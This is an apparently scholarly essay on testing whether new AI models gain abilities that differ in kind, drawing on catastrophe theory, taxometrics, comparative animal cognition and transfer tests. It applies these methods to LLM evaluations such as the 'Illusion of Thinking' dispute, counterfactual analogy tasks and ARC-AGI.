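Developmental psychologists faced the same problem with Jean Piaget's theory that children's thinking develops in stages. In one of his tests, an adult pours liquid from one glass into a narrower one and asks whether the amount has changed. Younger children say that the taller column contains more, while older children say that the amount is the same. Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed in 1992 that catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how smooth causes produce sudden changes, could show whether children really jump from one answer to the other. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, use an equation called the cusp:

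X³ − aX − b = 0

Here X is the behaviour, and a and b are the conditions that control it. When a is zero or negative, the equation has one solution, and X changes smoothly with b. When a is 3, it has three solutions for any b between −2 and 2, and the middle one is unstable. As b rises from −3 to 2, X rises smoothly from about −2.1 to −1. Once b passes 2, the low solution disappears and X jumps to 2. If b then falls again, X stays on the high solution until b reaches −2, where it drops from 1 to −2. This dependence on whether b is rising or falling is called hysteresis.

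Van der Maas and Molenaar list eight signs, or "flags", of such a change. Besides hysteresis, the flags include a sudden jump, bimodality, a range of intermediate behaviour that is never stable, and divergence, in which nearly identical starting points lead to opposite outcomes. Behaviour should also become unusually variable near the change, respond more strongly to disturbances and recover from them more slowly. Van der Maas and Molenaar treat a jump and bimodality as necessary but not sufficient, because a merely rapid improvement also produces both. Hysteresis and divergence are much better evidence.

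Psychologists have found the easier flags most often. Van der Maas and Molenaar tested 101 children in 11 sessions over seven months. Of the 31 who used both the younger and the older children's way of answering, 24 switched sharply between two sessions, within about three weeks. Visser and Speekenbrink (2014), in *It's a Catastrophe!*, analysed the answers of 779 people to four problems about a balance scale. Of these, 202 got all four wrong, 449 got all four right, and only 128 fell in between. Dividing people into two groups explained these scores better than a smooth rise in success with age.

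Hysteresis was harder to find in children. Van der Maas and Molenaar rolled a ball of clay into longer and longer sausages, then shortened them again, and asked 65 children at each step whether the weight had changed. Most children answered every question correctly, and the few informative patterns were inconclusive. Visser and Speekenbrink found a clearer case in an adult who judged whether strings of letters were words while the reward shifted between speed and accuracy. The participant switched from fast guessing to careful answers when the weight on accuracy reached 0.46 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but switched back only when it fell to 0.21.

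Testing for bimodality requires training many seeds at one size, and detecting a sudden jump requires closely spaced checkpoints from one run. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar models, adding layers produced something like divergence, splitting one cluster at 70% into two at opposite extremes. Comparing models of different sizes can't test for hysteresis, because each model is trained from scratch. A researcher could instead keep training one model while raising and then lowering the share of exam questions in its data, and record the shares at which it gains and loses the skill. The share would have to change slowly, because any system that takes time to learn and forget will lag in both directions, which could look like hysteresis.

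Even a full set of flags would not establish a difference in kind, because the cusp equation describes a threshold difference. The equation is smooth, and its jumps come from small changes in a and b.

### Types and continua

The psychologist Paul Meehl developed another set of tests, called taxometrics, to find out whether people vulnerable to schizophrenia form a separate type or lie at one end of a continuum. These tests use the relationships among several measurements, whereas the dip test uses a single score.

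Suppose some copies of a model carry digits and others don't, and all of them are tested on long addition, subtraction and multiplication. Among the copies that carry, a slightly better addition score barely helps predict the other two scores, and the same is true among those that don't. In a mixture of both, the three scores rise and fall together because carrying helps on every test. The researcher therefore sorts the copies by addition score, divides them into overlapping groups, and measures how strongly the subtraction and multiplication scores are related in each group. If there are two types of copy, this relationship peaks in the groups that mix them, whereas if the copies lie on a continuum, it stays roughly constant across groups.

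*Taxometric Analysis* (Ruscio and Wang, 2022) recommends at least 300 cases, with the smaller group containing at least 50 cases and at least 10% of the total. The groups should differ by at least 1.25 standard deviations on each measurement, and the measurements should be only weakly related within each group. Zhao and colleagues had 200 addition models per size and measured essentially one skill in each, so their data fall short of these recommendations. Applying the method to AI would require several hundred separately trained copies of one model and a set of tests that share little except the suspected skill.

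Pooling models of different sizes from different developers to reach 300 can create false types. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues warn in *Dimensions over categories* that combining distinct samples builds categories into the data. A pool of very small and very large models would probably look like two types for the same reason that Adler's barred rainbow looks like separate colours.

Haslam and colleagues reviewed 317 findings from psychology studies that had compared their data with data simulated from distinct types and from a continuum. Findings favouring a continuum outnumbered those favouring types by five to one. Of the findings made without such simulations, 57.8% had favoured types, compared with 16.7% of those made with them, and the reviewers conclude that many of the earlier types were probably spurious. AI researchers who find two peaks in a graph could run the same kind of simulation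 before concluding that there are two kinds of model.

A genuine type can still have a gradual cause. Ruscio and Wang point out that categories may arise when accumulating influences push a person over a threshold. Meehl wrote that "no statistic is self-interpreting" (quoted in the University of Minnesota's *Taxometrics using Coherent Cut Kinetics*, 2014).

### Models that developers train only once

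Repeating the run is least practical for frontier models, the most capable of their time, because developers normally train each one only once. A single run can show that a model of a given size and design can acquire a skill, but a run that doesn't produce the skill doesn't show that such a model can't acquire it. If 5% of runs would produce the skill, there is a 95% chance that a single run won't, and about a 60% chance that none of ten runs will. A developer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the skill at least once.

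The available substitutes are much smaller. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten runs at each of the five Pythia sizes up to 410 million parameters. They also describe an earlier set of ten seven-billion-parameter models whose intermediate versions are not public. The PolyPythias runs were mostly stable. On four benchmarks where every size scored above chance, only two of the fifty runs had unusual scores for their size, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training.

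This stability is compatible with the clusters that Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia models of the same sizes, because a broad benchmark averages over many skills, and a run that lacks one may have another. Van der Wal and colleagues found a hint of this in the individual answers. Runs of the same size had similar scores, but their agreement was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Similar benchmark totals across a few repeated runs are therefore weak evidence that a larger model would acquire any particular skill every time.

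Replacing the last layers, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen, is practical in larger models, but it leaves most of the original training in place, so it measures how reliably a model relearns a skill from what the lower layers retain. A skill that depends on chance events early in training could look completely reliable in this test, because every copy starts with the same lower layers.

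## Equalising the test conditions

Training more copies of a model helps only if the test reliably separates copies that have the ability from those that don't. A model can fail despite having the ability, because the instructions confuse it or it runs out of room to answer, and it can pass without the ability if something in the test gives the answer away. When comparing an old model with a new one, an evaluator therefore needs to vary everything else that could have caused the old model's failure before concluding that it lacks the ability. The evaluator also needs to look for cues that could have produced the new model's success before treating it as a new ability.

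### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1965 the psychologist M. E. Bitterman discussed fish that failed to improve at a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching. The fish might have been less capable than other animals, but they might also have been less hungry, less keen on the reward, or less able to see the stimuli or make the required response. Bitterman called these other factors contextual variables. They can change an animal's score without changing the ability the experimenter wants to measure.

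Euan Macphail, in *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), took this argument much further. Decades of experiments had failed to establish that any non-human vertebrate was more intelligent than another, and he considered three explanations. Psychologists might have exaggerated the effect of contextual variables and so dismissed real differences. Learning might have evolved separately for each way of life, which would make species impossible to compare. Or there might be no differences to find. Macphail preferred to adopt the last explanation, that non-human vertebrates differ neither in kind nor in degree of intelligence, as a null hypothesis to keep until evidence overturned it. He made an exception for humans, whose superiority he thought might come entirely from an inborn device for acquiring language.

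The hypothesis is hard to refute because, whenever a species fails, a defender can name another variable that nobody has checked. Macphail wrote that "there is no finite catalogue of potentially relevant contextual variables" (quoted by Colombo and Scarf, 2020, in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*). Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, is sympathetic to the hypothesis but accepts that, for this reason, nobody may ever be able to disprove it. The lack of a refutation is therefore weak evidence that the hypothesis is true.

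Bitterman's answer was control by systematic variation. An experimenter cannot make a fish and a rat equally hungry, because a day without food affects them differently, but can test the fish at many levels of hunger. If it fails at every level, hunger alone doesn't explain the failure, and the experimenter moves on to the size of the reward, the brightness of the lights and so on. But the effect of one variable can depend on the others, so the experimenter would also have to test combinations. Five variables with four settings each give 1,024 combinations, and the fish might succeed in only one of them. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, say that testing every variation is often impossible in practice.

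### Pigeons, crows and monkeys

Colombo and Scarf defend the half of Macphail's hypothesis that denies differences in kind between vertebrates, though they accept differences of degree. Their best evidence comes from pigeons that caught up with monkeys in a matching task, where the animal sees a sample image and must choose the same image from two options. After training on a few images, monkeys could match new ones, but pigeons usually couldn't, apparently because they had memorised each arrangement of the training images.

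In 1997 Anthony Wright varied how often pigeons had to peck the sample before the options appeared. Birds that pecked it once or not at all failed to match new images, while birds that pecked it 10 or 20 times succeeded. Colombo's birds then failed even with 20 pecks, but they had trained on two images, which make only four arrangements. Wright's had trained on three, which make 12 arrangements and are harder to memorise. With three images and 20 pecks, Colombo's pigeons matched new images as well as monkeys did.

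These changes affected the birds' training as well as the test. A pigeon that pecked once had probably never learned the matching rule, so its failure was genuine, and the later success shows only that pigeons can learn the rule. Another of Colombo and Scarf's examples comes closer to showing a hidden ability. In earlier experiments, pigeons learned to peck a list of images in a fixed order and were then tested on every possible pair. They did well on pairs that included the first or last image, but no better than chance on pairs from the middle of the list. Scarf and Colombo instead taught four birds the order A, B, C, D and mixed a few B–C pairs into the familiar four-image trials. All four birds did well within 16 such trials. The birds had already learned the order, and the abrupt change of format had concealed it. The retest doesn't explain why monkeys take longer to respond to images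 from later in the list and pigeons don't, a difference that suggests the two species may use different methods.

If an old model succeeds with only a better prompt, it already had the ability, but if it needs thousands of extra training examples, the training may have created the ability.

Bastos and Taylor dispute the null hypothesis about differences in degree. They argue that if contextual variables caused the differences between species, distant relatives should differ most, because a single test is least likely to suit them all. But great apes, crows and parrots can all work out where an object went after it moved out of sight inside a container. Lemurs, which are primates like the apes, and ring doves, which are birds like the crows, fail this test. A defender of the null hypothesis could reply that the relevant variables, such as an interest in handling objects, need not follow ancestry.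 Bastos and Taylor say that researchers have not tested animals enough to decide whether species differ in kind.

*Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) took the opposite approach to Colombo and Scarf by keeping the test almost identical for humans, macaques and crows. The subject sees a group of dots and, after a short delay, must respond only to another group with the same number. Nieder compared Weber fractions, the proportional difference between two numbers at which a subject can tell them apart half the time. For groups of 4 to 30 dots, the average was 0.55 for both the 20 people and the two macaques, and 1.42 for the two crows. This means people and macaques could tell 10 dots from about 16, while the crows needed about 24.

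Even here the conditions were not quite equal. Nieder notes that the wrong answers shown to the crows were further from the right number than in an earlier experiment, so the crows could be less precise. In that earlier experiment, with small numbers and closer alternatives, the same crows scored 0.49 and two macaques 0.36. The difference is still one of degree, but much smaller. Nieder also claims a difference in kind, because only some primates and birds have learned to match any number on demand, and he predicts that amphibians and reptiles never will. That claim rests largely on species nobody has trained on the task.

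Roger Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis* (1987), proposed keeping the apparatus, response and reward fixed within a species and making only the problem harder. He gave rats 300 odd-one-out problems, with five trials on each. The rats stayed at chance on the first trial of each new problem but beat chance on the second, so they could evidently perceive the objects, make the response and want the reward. Thomas concluded that they quickly learned which object was rewarded and had no concept of oddness. A journal rejected the study. Any refutation of Macphail would need such failures, and Thomas suspected that many others also go unpublished.

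In *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, their editorial for the collection that includes the three 2020 papers, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) report that virtually every contributor found no differences in kind and that most accepted differences of degree. This count is too high because it includes Nieder, who argues for a difference in kind, and Bastos and Taylor, who leave the question open.

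### An ability missed and an ability imagined

In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) use the examples of dogs and a horse to warn AI researchers about two opposite mistakes. The dogs took a test of object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. An experimenter puts a treat in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often search in the wrong place, so early researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later research found that the container distracts them. In 2014, Corsin Müller and colleagues showed that dogs did worse when a container was used, even if they could see the treat being moved. Other tests now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

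Bastos and Taylor recommend guarding against this mistake with a baseline, an easy task that any animal should pass if the method suits it. New Caledonian crows did badly on a test of self-control in which a person hid food by hand, but after learning to follow human hands, they did about as well as great apes. A baseline can still miss a variable that only the harder task introduces, so a good one includes everything in the hard task except the difficulty under study. Bastos and Taylor argue that mammals which can follow a visible object, but not one hidden in a container, probably fail because they lack understanding. The dogs show the weakness in this argument, because the container adds a distraction as well as making the problem harder.

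Clever Hans was a horse who became famous in Germany in the 1900s for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. People who knew the answer unknowingly tensed as he tapped and relaxed slightly when he reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw them relax. His real ability was reading human posture, not arithmetic. More questions of the same kind would never have exposed the error, because the questioner would have given the same cue each time.

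Voudouris and colleagues find both mistakes in AI research. Image-recognition networks can look as capable as people, yet changes too small for a person to notice can make their accuracy collapse. These networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture. Language models can look worse at arithmetic than they are, because they read numbers as tokens that may each hold several digits. A model that groups digits in threes from the left reads 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, and 765433 as 765 and 433. To add the two numbers, it has to combine the 7 with the last digit of 433, which it receives as a single unit. Placing a comma after every third digit from the right would make the groups line up. Voudouris and colleagues cite Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse, who found that arithmetic improved greatly once they had reduced this problem.

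### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a public argument over whether poor results were due to the AI systems tested or to flaws in the test. The researchers studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They distrusted the usual maths benchmarks, partly because models had done worse on a 2025 school competition than on the 2024 one, although people had done better on the 2025 one. The models might have seen the older problems in training, so the researchers used puzzles whose size they could adjust.

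One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small versions, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They also wrote out less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

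Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test conditions had caused the failures. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The Apple team included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and marked the models wrong for not solving them. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped early and output a note that the full list of moves would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models succeeded with 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, though he ran only a few trials.

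The output limit doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move, so the 255-move solution needs roughly 2,600 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues add that the first mistake with eight disks typically came at around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reached the same conclusion about token limits by giving models 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks and checking that no answer was cut short.

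Errors accumulating at a constant rate per move cannot explain it either. A model that solves 95% of five-disk puzzles makes a mistake on about one move in 600, assuming its mistakes are independent. At that rate, it would solve about two-thirds of eight-disk puzzles. The error rate per move must therefore have risen with the number of disks.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the length of the task caused the failures on Tower of Hanoi. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for only the next few moves, then repeated this from each new position. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving back and forth without end. But on River Crossing, the same model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs once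 the boat was large enough. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leave very few workable moves.

Each side was therefore right about part of the evidence. The failures on impossible River Crossing puzzles were not evidence about the models' abilities. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles, and point out that their models had already failed with three pairs. Gemini solved the three-pair version, but Apple had not tested Gemini, so the different result may be due to the model. The Tower of Hanoi failures persisted when the answers were shorter, so a limit on output cannot fully explain them.

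When Lawsen asked for a program, the models succeeded where they had failed, but the request also changed the ability under test from carrying out a procedure to writing one down. The program is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen in training, which is why Shojaee and colleagues refused to allow programming tools. An evaluator could test whether the models understood the puzzle or recited the program by changing a rule so that the textbook program no longer works.

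### Prompts, tools and token budgets

Developers usually run a model inside a scaffold, software that supplies instructions, tools and memory and passes results back to the model. Scaffolding, prompting and further training are all part of elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more. An evaluator who tested an old model with the weak set-up and a new model with the strong one could therefore find a gain of about 29 percentage points even if the models were identical. The same paper cites Ndzomga's comparison of 33 scaffolds, in which scores shifted but the ranking of models stayed stable. Unequal elicitation may therefore distort the size of a jump more than the order of the models.

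Test conditions are easier to vary systematically with software than with fish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and let them resubmit answers repeatedly, and it regards even the resulting scores as a lower bound. Extra tokens helped little on a set of medical questions. The study could not determine whether the models lacked the knowledge, the automatic grader had reached its ceiling, or the scaffold suited the task badly.

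Settings also tend to change together. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested a new scaffold on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, keeping the model and effort setting the same. Scores rose with the new scaffold, but it also used more tokens in every comparison, so the paper could not determine whether the scaffold's design or the extra tokens had helped.

Some help goes beyond elicitation. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested weaker models on questions about what characters in a story believe or intend, using scaffolds written by strong models. The weaker models improved greatly because the strong model had already worked out the structure of the problems and built it into the scaffold. Part of the weaker model's success is therefore due to the scaffold, much as part of Hans's was due to his questioner. Weaker models also gained the most, which resembles Colombo and Scarf's view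 that animals differ mainly in how carefully an experimenter must arrange the conditions.

### A protocol for comparing two models

An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model has an ability that an old one lacks can proceed as follows.

1. Check that every question has a solution and that the marking accepts a correct answer in any reasonable form.
2. Give both models a baseline with the same format, length and tools as the real test but without its difficulty. For the Tower of Hanoi, this could be copying out a list of 255 moves. If a model fails the baseline, its failure on the real test can't count as a missing ability.
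3. Choose the best prompt and scaffold for each model separately, using practice questions and spending equal effort on both. Identical settings may favour one model.
4. Run both models at several token budgets. Report the full range of scores, including a comparison at equal cost.
5. Look for cues behind the new model's successes. Use unpublished questions, change the rules of familiar puzzles and remove any part of the scaffold that contains the solution.
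6. Report results from further training separately, because training can create an ability as well as reveal one.
7. If the old model succeeds reliably in any condition that doesn't supply the answer, conclude that the ability is not new. If it fails in all of them, list the conditions and limit the claim to those.

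## Testing transfer to new problems

Two learners can reach the same score under the same conditions and still have learned different things. A transfer test is meant to tell them apart. The evaluator trains both until they do equally well, then gives them problems that differ from the training problems in one chosen way. For example, a model that has memorised its answers instead of learning to carry will fail on new sums. Success shows only that the learner did not rely on what was changed, so how much the evaluator can learn from the test depends on what they choose to change.

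### Learning how to learn

The psychologist Harry Harlow ran the classic experiment on rhesus monkeys in 1949. A monkey saw two objects, one of which hid food. On the first trial it could only guess, but the result showed which object to choose on the second. After several trials with the same pair, Harlow brought out a new pair. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the monkeys were right on 52% of second trials over the first eight problems and on more than 90% over the last 112 of the 344 problems. No common feature marked the objects that hid food, so the monkeys had improved at learning itself, which Harlow called forming a learning set.

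One explanation, which Medin doubted, is that the monkeys had learned a rule to stay with an object that brought a reward and switch from one that didn't. Under that rule, a correct first guess and a wrong one are equally useful, because both reveal the right object. But monkeys did better after a correct guess early in training and after a wrong one later. Medin proposed that feedback from an expected reward generalises from the objects in one problem to similar objects in the next, which requires no abstract rule.

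The choice of training problems also mattered. Monkeys given 2,000 trials on just six pairs of objects did no better on new pairs than untrained monkeys. Five others trained on every combination of only four objects, so the same object was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and they immediately did well on new pairs. Variety helped most when it kept the monkeys from succeeding by preferring particular objects.

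### The Transfer Index

Contextual variables such as eyesight and dexterity make raw learning speeds hard to compare between species. The psychologist Duane Rumbaugh dealt with this by bringing every animal to the same level before testing it. The animal learns which of two objects hides food until it is right 67% of the time or, in a stricter version, 84%. The experimenter then swaps the rewards without warning and runs 11 more trials, ignoring the first because the animal can't yet know about the swap. Whitham, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Does Joystick Training Facilitate Relational Learning?*, calculate the score as

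Transfer Index = reversal accuracy / training accuracy

Two invented species show why Rumbaugh used two training levels.

| | Trained to 67% | Trained to 84% |
|---|---|---|
| Species A, reversal accuracy | 65% | 75% |
| Species A, Transfer Index | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Species B, reversal accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Species B, Transfer Index | 0.90 | 0.54 |

After the easier training, the two species look much alike. Extra training then helps A and harms B. We would expect this if A has learned that exactly one object is rewarded, and so switches after a single unexpected result, while B has only formed a stronger habit of choosing the old object. The index falls for both species because its denominator has risen by a quarter. An evaluator has to compare the reversal accuracies to see A's improvement.

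Rumbaugh compared them for 121 primates in *Primate Language and Cognition* (1995). With stricter training, prosimians (lemurs and their relatives) and small monkeys generally did worse after the reversal, while great apes and larger monkeys did better. Some animals trained to 67% scored about 78% after the reversal. He called this "a qualitative shift". In *The Foundations of Primate Intelligence and Language Skills* (2010), Rumbaugh, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues interpret it as a move from associative learning, which links an object to a reward, to relational learning, which finds a principle covering a whole class of problems. They think all primates begin with associative learning and that the capacity to advance to relational learning grows with brain volume.

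The brain data fit this account only loosely. Across species, the change in reversal accuracy correlated with brain weight (0.84), but slightly more strongly with body weight (0.88). A measure of brain size relative to body size did not significantly predict the change. Squirrel monkeys score higher than gorillas on that measure but transfer much less.

The shift is also less abrupt than the word "qualitative" suggests. The effect of extra training goes from a loss to a gain as brain size increases, and a species that loses one point is close to one that gains a point. The effect would cross zero in the same way if every primate used a mixture of habits and rules, with larger-brained species relying more on rules. The sign of the effect shows which process has more influence, but a small-brained species could show a loss whether its relational ability was weak or absent.

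### Could the animals know the rule but fail to stop?

An animal might understand that the reward can switch between objects and still be unable to stop reaching for the one that used to be rewarded. In *Serial reversal learning and behavioural flexibility in two species of Neotropical parrots*, Van Horik and Emery describe this as a problem of inhibition, which stricter training would make worse by strengthening the old response.

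Bonté, Kemp and Fagot (2014), in *Age effects on transfer index performance and executive control in baboons*, tested 19 baboons aged 1 to 14 to find the process behind Transfer Index scores. Most of them had already done two other tests. Older baboons did better at redirecting a moving hand when its target moved, while younger baboons did better on an adapted card-sorting test, which required them to drop one sorting rule and take up another. Younger baboons also did better on the Transfer Index, so Bonté and colleagues concluded that the index depends more on cognitive flexibility than on control of movement.

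The evidence is suggestive at best. Among 17 baboons, persistent errors on the card-sorting test correlated at 0.47 with persistent errors after a reversal (p = 0.06), and age could have produced both. Stopping a hand is also only one form of inhibition, and giving up a sorting rule or an object that used to be rewarded may require other forms. The study makes poor motor control an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the baboons lacked the rule.

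The same data show how the index can mislead. The baboons' group index fell from 1.05 to 0.80 with stricter training, which Bonté and colleagues interpreted as a sign of associative learning. But reversal accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 67.3%. Even if accuracy had not changed, the index would have fallen to 0.84. Four of the 19 baboons did better after the stricter training, and individual accuracies ranged widely within this one species, from 37% to 82%.

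Neither brain size nor closeness to apes guarantees the pattern. Van Horik and Emery tested eight parrots, whose brains are far smaller than a baboon's, and those trained to the stricter level made fewer errors after a reversal, as apes do. Results for rhesus monkeys are mixed, with some showing ape-like gains on computerised tests. Whitham and colleagues tested whether learning to use a joystick itself changes how monkeys learn. Thirteen capuchins averaged 0.47 on the index before joystick training and 0.62 after it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

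Amici, Aureli and Call (2010), in *Monkeys and Apes*, add that the index covers only visual learning, and that studies have often compared untrained monkeys with apes that had years of human training. They gave three other tasks to three monkey species and the four great apes. Apes and monkeys differed at following food hidden under cups that changed places, but did not divide clearly at remembering where food was or at choosing which cloth to pull to bring food closer.

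### Sameness and symbols

Harlow's monkeys and Rumbaugh's primates met new objects, but they had to learn a relation between an object and food. A harder test requires learning a relation between the objects themselves. An animal sees two pictures and must touch the lower one if they are the same, or a white box if they are different. A training set of eight pictures gives only 64 pairings to memorise. With 128 pictures there are 16,384, and learning the relation becomes much easier than memorising the pairs.

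Rhesus and capuchin monkeys did as well on new pictures as on familiar ones once the training set reached 128 pictures, and pigeons did once it reached 256. Equal performance matters because a lower score on new pictures is hard to interpret. If an animal scores 90% on familiar pairs and 70% on new ones, when guessing would give 50%, it might be applying the relation on half the new trials and guessing on the rest, or it might be relying throughout on a partial resemblance to old pictures.

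At smaller set sizes, pigeons looked as though they lacked the concept. *Abstract concept learning carryover effects* traces part of the gap to their training history. Pigeons that began with 32 or 64 pictures transferred as well as monkeys did at those sizes, while those that began with eight did worse even after the set grew. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) found that, in these relatives of the crow, accuracy on new pictures rose linearly with the logarithm of the set size, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of percentage points. An experimenter who used only one set size might have reported a difference in kind, but the full curves show that the species differ in how much variety they need.

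New pictures can also be new in different ways. In the matching experiments that Colombo and Scarf use to rank pigeons as equal to monkeys, both species succeeded when the new pair was a colour and a shape but failed when it was two shapes.

A correct answer to a new question may not require reasoning about relations. Suppose an animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then sees B and D together for the first time. It could choose B by reasoning from the order of the letters, but Colombo and Scarf describe a simpler model in which the animal treats the new pair as one of three pairs, picked at random. A third of the time it treats the pair as B and C and chooses B. A third of the time it treats it as C and D, avoids D, and again chooses B. Otherwise it guesses. It therefore chooses B five times in six, or 83%, which is close to what many animals do.

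Two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, passed a more demanding test. They already used dozens of lexigrams, geometric symbols that stood for particular foods and tools. Rumbaugh and colleagues report that the chimpanzees learned to label three food symbols with a new symbol meaning "food" and three tool symbols with another meaning "tool". They then labelled 16 symbols that the experimenters had held back, and made one error between them. Even on a single pass through the 16, a chimpanzee that was guessing would make at most one error only about once in 4,000 attempts.

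The chimpanzees could not have worked out which label to use from the symbols' shapes, so they must have drawn on what the symbols stood for. Rumbaugh and colleagues conclude that the symbols had meaning for the chimpanzees. That is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show how rich the meaning was. The chimpanzees had eaten the foods and used the tools, and they could have chosen between the two labels if a symbol simply reminded them of eating or of using a tool.

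### Reversals and altered alphabets in language models

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran a test similar to Rumbaugh's reversal on language models in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They gave models a prompt with labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, but swapped the labels. Small models kept giving the usual labels, while the largest followed the swapped ones. Further training to follow instructions made models more likely to keep to the usual meanings, a result similar to that of the small monkeys, which did worse after more training. The inhibition reading applies here too, because a small model might detect the swap and still be unable to override what it had learned about the word "positive".

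A longer dispute concerned analogies. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 equalled or beat university students on most of the problems they tested. Holyoak had co-written "Darwin's mistake", which argued that only humans reason this way. Some of the problems were number puzzles that the researchers had made themselves, so GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. Others used letter strings. For example, if abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? The usual answer is ijkm, which replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

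Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the models depended on the familiar alphabet. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they rearranged the alphabet or replaced it with symbols, and told the solver the new order. If b and m trade places, for example, the alphabet begins a, m, c, d and later runs j, k, l, b, n. If amcd changes to amce, jklb should change to jkln, but a solver that falls back on the ordinary alphabet will write jklc. People did about as well with altered alphabets as with the normal one, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped sharply. The models could usually name the next letter in the new order when asked directly, so they had understood the instructions.

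In *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that altered alphabets also test counting, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models of that period counted badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved such problems about as well as people did.

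Using a tool can change which ability is tested, as it did with the Tower of Hanoi, but that objection is weaker here because no textbook program solves an analogy in a made-up alphabet. GPT-4 still had to find the relation before it could write code to apply it. Lewis and Mitchell's result about robustness is still sound, since people managed without a computer, but it gives less support to the stronger claim that the models had no general grasp of the relation. All the models involved date from 2023 or earlier, and the current evidence on new rules comes from harder tests.

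### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule, such as filling every enclosed shape with red, and apply it to another grid. Since almost every task has its own rule, the test holds out the rule as well as the example. It assumes only basic knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object.

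ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the grid puzzles but made their rules harder to combine and apply. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so an agent that wins slowly by trial and error gets little credit.

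Scores on both have risen quickly. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the games with *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

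These results show that language models can work out unfamiliar rules of this sort. Whether this is a new kind of ability depends on how the models came to succeed.

Scores can rise because of contamination, meaning that test questions or close copies of them were in the training data. Evaluators can check for it by writing a new test that matches the old one. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with school arithmetic in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest did about as well as before. ARC Prize keeps some tasks unpublished for official scoring, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 70.3%.

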